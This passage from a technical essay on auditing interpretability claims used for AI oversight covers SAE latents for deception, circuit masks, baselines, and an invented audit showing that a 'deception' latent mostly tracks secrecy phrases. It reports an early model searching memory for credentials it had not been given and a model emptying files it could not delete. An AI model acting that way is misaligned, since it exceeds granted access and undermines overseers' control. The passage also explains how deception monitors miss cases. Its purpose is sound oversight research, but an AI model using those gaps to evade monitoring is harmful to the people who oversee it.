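$$S_i(k) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial a_i}\,(a_{i,k} - a_i)\right]$$

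This is the same straight-line estimate as in attribution patching, and it failed for the same reason, which is that the slope poorly predicts the effect of a large change. The operation with the best score usually changed the unit's output a lot, with a median squared change of 0.42, compared with 0.000003 for the most probable operation. Some choices with good scores raised the loss considerably. Restricting the choice to small changes seemed to help at first, but the advantage disappeared when Gerlach tested the choices on different data.

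The score was more useful for checking the most probable operation than for replacing it. It predicted the effect of fixing a unit to that operation much better than the unit's certainty did, with average rank correlations of 0.58 to 0.99 in different layers, compared with 0.02 to 0.45. Gerlach therefore fixed units one by one as their scores became favourable and let the rest of the network adapt. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 for two small network designs:

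| When units become hard | Compact-S | TreeLogicNet-S |
|---|---|---|
| After training | 64.6% | 59.3% |
| One by one during training | 66.3% | 60.8% |
| All at once during training | 66.4% | 60.5% |

Fixing all units at once worked about as well as the careful schedule, so most of the benefit seems to come from continuing to train after the gates are made discrete. Choosing the most probable operation is still the practical option.

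Logic gate networks lose no accuracy when they are rounded at the right time, but using only logic gates makes them less accurate than ordinary networks, which exceed 95% on CIFAR-10. They also aren't readable as a whole. A single "and" gate is easy to understand, but the network in *Mind the Gap* has about three million gates.

### Telling a meaningful gate from a leaking one

In a pure bottleneck model, the simplest check is to look for inputs with identical rounded concepts but different answers. Only the fractional values can explain the difference. The developer can then train a new label predictor on the rounded concepts and compare its accuracy with the original's. Retraining matters because a predictor trained only on fractional values may do badly on rounded ones even if nothing leaked.

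If accuracy falls when the soft values are rounded to 0 or 1, those values may have carried either uncertainty about the concept or unrelated information that the model used. Having people relabel the concept on inputs with values of 0.6 and 0.9 can help distinguish the two. If the labellers are equally sure in both groups, the difference in values probably doesn't reflect the concept. Checking that the concept is present in 60% of inputs with a value of 0.6 isn't enough, because an accurate value can still reveal the class. For example, if the concept is present in 90% of one class of ambiguous images and 60% of another, values of 0.9 and 0.6 would be accurate but would also show which class each image belongs to.

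Interventions test whether the label predictor uses the concepts as people understand them. Parisini and colleagues treat a drop in accuracy after correcting the concepts as proof of leakage in bottleneck models, but they treat good performance after correction as only weak evidence against it. Espinosa Zarlenga's model with 500 extra units shows why this evidence is weak, because the model responds well to corrections but still uses unnamed information.

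None of these checks detects hard concepts that work as an identification code. To detect them, a developer can train another label predictor on the same number of meaningless concepts, such as random dividing lines through the input space. If it is nearly as accurate as the predictor trained on named concepts, the real model's accuracy is no evidence that the names matter. For a selector, the developer can test the selections with a predictor trained on random masks, ideally ones that keep about as many features as the selector does. Jethani and colleagues trained their test predictor on masks that kept about half the pixels, so its accuracy on a single pixel is less reliable than its accuracy on larger selections.

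## Checking a claim before relying on it for oversight

Suppose a developer tells an auditor that a latent detects deception, or that a circuit carries out refusal. The auditor has to accept or reject the claim, usually without time to repeat the research behind it. The six checks below cover the errors that smooth methods cause, starting with the checks that take the least work. If a claim fails a check, the auditor should reword it before going on to the next.

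| Check | "This latent detects deception" | "This circuit carries out refusal" |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Restate the claim as yes or no | The latent is above a fixed threshold on deceptive replies and below it on honest ones | With only these connections intact, the model refuses the same requests as before |
| 2. Make soft values hard | Replace strengths by on or off, and count misses and false alarms | Round the mask and rerun held-out prompts |
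| 3. Intervene exactly | Change only whether a reply is deceptive, then remove the latent from the model | Disable the circuit and count refusals |
| 4. Compare with baselines | Repeat the search in a dictionary with random directions | Test random circuits of the same size, and repeat the search in an untrained model |
| 5. Look for another answer | Retrain the dictionary from a new starting point | Search again with a penalty on the first circuit's connections |
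| 6. Report the gap | Give the hard score beside the soft one and the baseline's | The same |

### Turning a label into a testable claim

Labeling a latent "deception" can mean that it is active when the model deceives, that removing it makes the model more honest, or that adding it makes the model deceive. Each claim can be true without the others. Monitoring requires only the first, since a latent can reliably indicate deception even if the model doesn't use it. A developer who plans to delete the latent needs the second to be true.

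An average can hide that the first claim is false. Suppose a latent's average strength is 0.6 on deceptive replies and 0.1 on honest ones. It could have a strength of 3.0 on a fifth of the deceptive replies and be off on the rest, in which case a monitor relying on it would miss 80% of deceptive replies. Counting how many replies of each kind exceed a fixed threshold would reveal this. If the strengths come from an L1 dictionary, the refinement test shows whether they are too low. If the developer says the latent is new, latent scaling shows how much of the concept the base model already had.

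### Latents that match a feature but never signal it

A latent can point in a feature's direction and still be inactive when the feature is present. Bal tested how often this happens in the toy network with 22 represented features, using a good TopK dictionary with 4 active latents and a degraded one with 13. For each feature, Bal took the latent closest to it in direction, ignoring sign, and ran 500 inputs that contained only that feature.

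Two of the 22 matched latents were never on in the good dictionary, compared with 17 in the degraded one. Bal calls such latents causally inert, because removing a latent that is already at zero cannot change anything. Only one of the 17 had passed the usual test of recovery, a cosine similarity of at least 0.90, although the abstract says they all had. The other 16 were poor matches, so it is less surprising that they stayed off.

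Bal then retrained both dictionaries with a procedure that gives identical results on every run. The good dictionary again had 2 inert latents among 22. In the other, 18 features (82%) now passed the recovery test, and 3 of their latents were inert. Only about 11% of features had passed at this setting before, with a variation of 6 percentage points between runs. The increase is far larger than that variation, so the second experiment probably didn't examine the same kind of degraded dictionary, and the figure of 17 out of 22 may be specific to the first run.

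The retrained dictionaries had inert latents because the toy network had stored some features in pairs that point in opposite directions, with a cosine of about −0.9999. One latent was the best match for both features in a pair. Since a latent's strength cannot be negative, it was always on for one feature and never for the other. But subtracting its direction from the activations raised the output for the second feature, in one case by 310 times the average change in the other outputs. All five inert latents behaved this way, so a developer could use them to steer the second feature but not to monitor it.

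An auditor can catch this case without any intervention by keeping the sign of the cosine, which would show that the latent points the wrong way. Bal also tested only the best match for each feature. Another latent with a slightly lower similarity might have signalled the feature correctly, so testing several candidates is worthwhile.

Bal also tried the procedure on a published dictionary for GPT-2 small. For each of 83 concepts, such as beekeeping and astronomy, Bal computed a direction by taking the difference between the average activations on 8 prompts about the concept and 8 about something else. Only 7 concepts had a latent whose cosine with that direction was at least 0.5, and one of those latents was never on. One in seven is consistent with a true rate from under 1% to 58%, so the test shows that the problem can occur in a real dictionary but not how common it is. A single latent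 was also the closest match for eight unrelated concepts, including cryptography and law, which an auditor who looked up the best latent for only one of them would not have noticed.

### Changing the text, then the model

A latent can activate on every deceptive example because of something else the examples share. To rule this out, the auditor has to change the text. Ma, Liang and colleagues did this in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) for latents that appear to represent reasoning. In each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they selected the 100 latents whose activations differed most between step-by-step reasoning and ordinary web text. They then inserted into the web text a few of the words or phrases that activate each latent most strongly.

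Between 45% and 90% of the latents became more active, depending on the combination, but this range includes small effects. In the 14 combinations for the main models, the share with a large effect was between 23% and 66%.

For latents that did not respond to inserted words, Ma and colleagues asked a language model to find counterexamples. It wrote texts without reasoning that raised the latent's activation above half its maximum, and paraphrases of real reasoning that lowered it below 5% of the maximum. None of the 248 latents they examined counted as a reasoning feature. Many responded instead to phrases such as "Let's break down".

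This standard is strict, because a determined search would probably also find a few counterexamples for a monitor that is right 95% of the time. The test refutes the claim that a latent represents reasoning itself, but an auditor needs error rates on realistic text to decide whether the latent is a useful detector. Ma and colleagues point out that reasoning may be spread over many latents, which a search for individual latents would miss.

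Ma and colleagues suggest that sparsity itself favours cue words over the reasoning they accompany. Soft thresholding shows how this can happen. Suppose a typical cue word contributes a strength of 1.0 along one direction, and the reasoning contributes a vector of the same length spread over 25 perpendicular directions, at 0.2 each. An L1 penalty with $\lambda = 0.6$ subtracts 0.3 from every strength, which leaves the cue at 0.7 and reduces all 25 parts of the reasoning to zero. Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for TopK. Deception can also take many forms, so a latent that a developer selects by comparing deceptive with honest text could likewise track a cue rather than the deception.

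Testing a claim about what the model does with a latent requires changing the model itself. If a developer's evidence is a gradient estimate, the reliability score shows how much to distrust it, but the auditor should still remove the latent and measure the result. The effect of adding a latent's direction is harder to interpret. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which reports the model's safety tests, gives an example. In one transcript, an early version of the model searched a computer's memory for login credentials it had not been given. Adding the direction of a latent for "unsafe and risky code" mostly stopped the search, because the model refused to continue. Subtracting the direction also stopped it, because the model never considered the search and worked on the task by ordinary means. An auditor who had tried only adding or only subtracting would have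 drawn the wrong conclusion about the latent's role. The effect also depends on the strength of the change. In other settings, moderate amplification made the bad behaviour more frequent, and stronger amplification led mostly to refusals.

### Random dictionaries on the same tests

Dictionaries have tens of thousands of latents, so some will match almost any concept by chance. To measure the effect of these chance matches, Korznikov and colleagues trained dictionaries whose directions could not move far from their random starting values. The table compares these dictionaries with ordinary ones at 160 active latents on the language model Gemma-2-2B.

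| Test | Ordinary dictionary | Kept near random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance reconstructed | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Predicting when a latent is on from its description | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Recognising a concept from one latent | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

An interpretability score of 0.87 therefore doesn't show that a developer's dictionary learned the model's features. But the "near random" directions could still learn more than a reader might expect. Each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value, so it could turn by up to 37 degrees. That is enough for a latent that starts perpendicular to a feature to reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with it.

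Dictionaries with completely fixed random directions are a cleaner baseline. They reconstructed only 0.58 of the variance and scored between 0.57 and 0.62 on changing facts, so training the directions makes a difference on those tests. On recognising a concept from one latent, they reached 0.70 at 225 active latents, the same as an ordinary dictionary. Their encoders could still learn when to switch each latent on, which may explain their recognition score. An auditor should ask for this baseline on the same task as the claim.

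The tests also need checking. Chanin ran a standard set of them five times on one dictionary, changing only the test's random seed. For a test of recognition from a single latent, two single scores had to differ by at least 0.035 to be reliably different when the test used five datasets, but only by 0.004 when it used 113. The 0.03 gap in the table's third row is too small for a single run of the five-dataset test to detect.

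Chanin advises against using two of the tests at all. Spurious correlation removal measures whether deleting a few latents corrects a biased classifier. Targeted probe perturbation measures whether deleting the latents for one category leaves other categories intact. When the tests deleted 500 latents, both scores fell as training went on, which would imply that the untrained dictionary was better. On artificial data, spurious correlation removal also scored a dictionary made of the true features below 11 of 35 trained ones. If a developer's case for a latent relies on either test, the auditor should treat that case as untested.

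The selected circuit should preserve refusal better than random circuits of the same size. If it doesn't, the selected connections are not special. The search should also find no good circuit in a model with random weights.

### Whether the same features come back

A feature that belongs to the model should reappear when someone trains the dictionary again. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared dictionaries trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with one trained on 500 million. They paired the latents one to one, first by encoder direction and then by decoder direction. A latent counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both cosines were above 0.7. For BatchTopK dictionaries on Gemma-2-2B:

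| Training tokens | Same partner in both pairings | Shared latents |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 67% | 2% |
| 25 million | 80% | 17% |
| 50 million | 83% | 29% |

By 25 million tokens, reconstruction was already close to the largest run's, although five in six latents had no close match in that run. Sharing a partner is weak evidence that two latents mean the same thing. In one pair with moderately similar directions, one latent responded to medical topics and the other to mathematical expressions and code.

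The overlap between independent runs may be lower still. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, both latents have the same position in their dictionaries, out of many thousands, which would be very unlikely unless the two runs had started from the same random values. Korznikov and colleagues observed that directions tend to stay near their starting values during training, so two runs could agree partly because they started from the same values. An auditor should therefore ask for retraining with a different seed. According to Chanin, earlier work by Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose found that runs with different seeds shared only about 30% of their features.

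A latent that does not reappear can still reflect something real. Ghosh and colleagues cite work from 2026 in which unstable latents clustered in small subspaces that did reappear. In that case, several sets of directions describe the same part of the activations equally well, and the claim should be about the subspace. The second search in the table checks for the same problem in circuits, since one behaviour can have several circuits that score equally well.

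### What developers have reported

Anthropic's system cards show that a leading developer uses interpretability in its safety work. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) covers model diffing and the suppression of representations of being tested. In its June 2026 summary of Claude Mythos 5's alignment assessment, Anthropic wrote that interpretability analyses indicate the model is aware that some of its reckless actions are transgressive while it takes them.

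The Mythos Preview card gives the most detail about how latents affected decisions. During training, Anthropic sampled transcripts, recorded the highest activation of SAE latents for concepts such as deception and reward hacking, and flagged transcripts in the top 1% relative to a calibration set. A Claude-based program grouped the flagged transcripts and removed uninteresting cases, such as text that merely discussed deception. Staff then read the most worrying groups. Anthropic sometimes fixed training problems that it found this way. One flagged transcript came from a faulty scenario that required the model to delete files without giving it a tool to do so, and the model emptied the files instead.

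This use avoids several of the errors in earlier sections. The threshold comes from the dictionary's output, so shrinkage matters little, and a person reads the transcript before anyone acts on it. The main drawback is false alarms. If 50 latents were independent and each flagged 1% of ordinary transcripts, about 40% of ordinary transcripts would get at least one flag, so the filtering has to work well. False negatives are harder to notice because nobody reads unflagged transcripts.

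The card also reports that Anthropic used steering to test which representations affect destructive actions. It compared the effect of suppressing representations of being tested with the effect of vectors from unrelated sentence pairs, such as a train arriving and a train leaving. As a second method, Anthropic used a model trained to describe activations in words, although its descriptions can contain made-up details. In two cases, the descriptions suggested that the studied model's activations represented a grader that its output did not mention. Anthropic states that it did not test whether this affected the output. In one of the two cases, the SAE showed no latent for awareness of a grader, and Anthropic attributed this to the SAE's limits rather than concluding that the awareness was absent.

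The card's section on model internals does not report a comparison with random dictionaries or a retrained SAE, or error rates for individual latents. These omissions matter more for statements about what the model knows, which depend on the latents' labels, than for finding suspicious transcripts. The section does not list learned circuit masks or crosscoders among its methods. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding as a risk of using interpretability for safety. Reporting the missing comparisons would reduce that risk.

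### An invented audit

The following case and its numbers are invented. A developer wants to stop reviewing conversations in which latent 812 of its SAE is off, because "latent 812 detects deception". As evidence, it reports that the latent activates more strongly on a randomly chosen deceptive reply than on a randomly chosen honest one 97% of the time, where chance is 50%. A gradient estimate also ranks the latent first for its effect on deceptive replies.

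The auditor first restates the claim to say that, at a threshold of 0.2 chosen on the developer's examples, the latent should be on in at least 90% of new deceptive replies and at most 5% of new honest ones. The auditor then collects 200 of each and replaces each strength with on or off. The latent is on in 184 deceptive replies (92%) and 10 honest ones (5%), so the claim passes. The developer's score, recomputed from these on/off values with ties counting half, is $(0.92 + 0.95)/2 = 0.935$, which gives a discretisation gap of 0.035.

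The claim fails at the third check. Many of the deceptive replies contain phrases such as "keep this secret", so the auditor changes only the wording:

| Replies | Latent on |
|---|---|
| Deceptive, original | 184 of 200 |
| Deceptive, secrecy phrases removed | 50 of 200 |
| Honest, original | 10 of 200 |
| Honest, secrecy phrases added | 130 of 200 |

The rewritten deceptive replies make the same false statements, but the latent now misses 75% of those replies. Removing the latent from the model lowers the share of deceptive replies in a set of test scenarios from 42% to 41%, no more than removing a random latent does. The gradient ranking was also wrong, and a reliability score of 1.4 had already suggested it might be.

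The auditor continues, because the latent might still be useful as a detector of secrecy. In a dictionary with fixed random directions, the latent that does best on the developer's examples scores 0.90 on the 400 new replies. A simple search for ten secrecy phrases scores 0.92. The trained latent scores 0.935, which is hardly better than either.

For the fifth check, the auditor looks for other latents that pass the same test. One, labeled "making excuses", is active in 183 deceptive replies and 9 honest ones, which gives the same score of 0.935. On 10,000 ordinary conversations, latent 812 flags 310 and the other latent flags 290, but they share only 40. The auditor cannot tell from the developer's examples which latent is the better detector, although the choice would change most of the conversations reviewers read. When the auditor retrains the dictionary with a new seed, the closest match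 to latent 812 has a cosine similarity of only 0.45 to it.

The audit report lists a soft score of 0.97, a hard score of 0.935, and a score of 0.60 when the deceptive replies contain no secrecy phrases, alongside the baselines of 0.90 and 0.92. According to the report, the evidence supports the claim that the latent "often responds to talk of secrecy", but not the claim that it "detects deception". The developer may use the latent to add conversations to the review queue, but not to remove any. If it were used to remove them, about 75 of 100 deceptive conversations without secrecy phrases would go unread.
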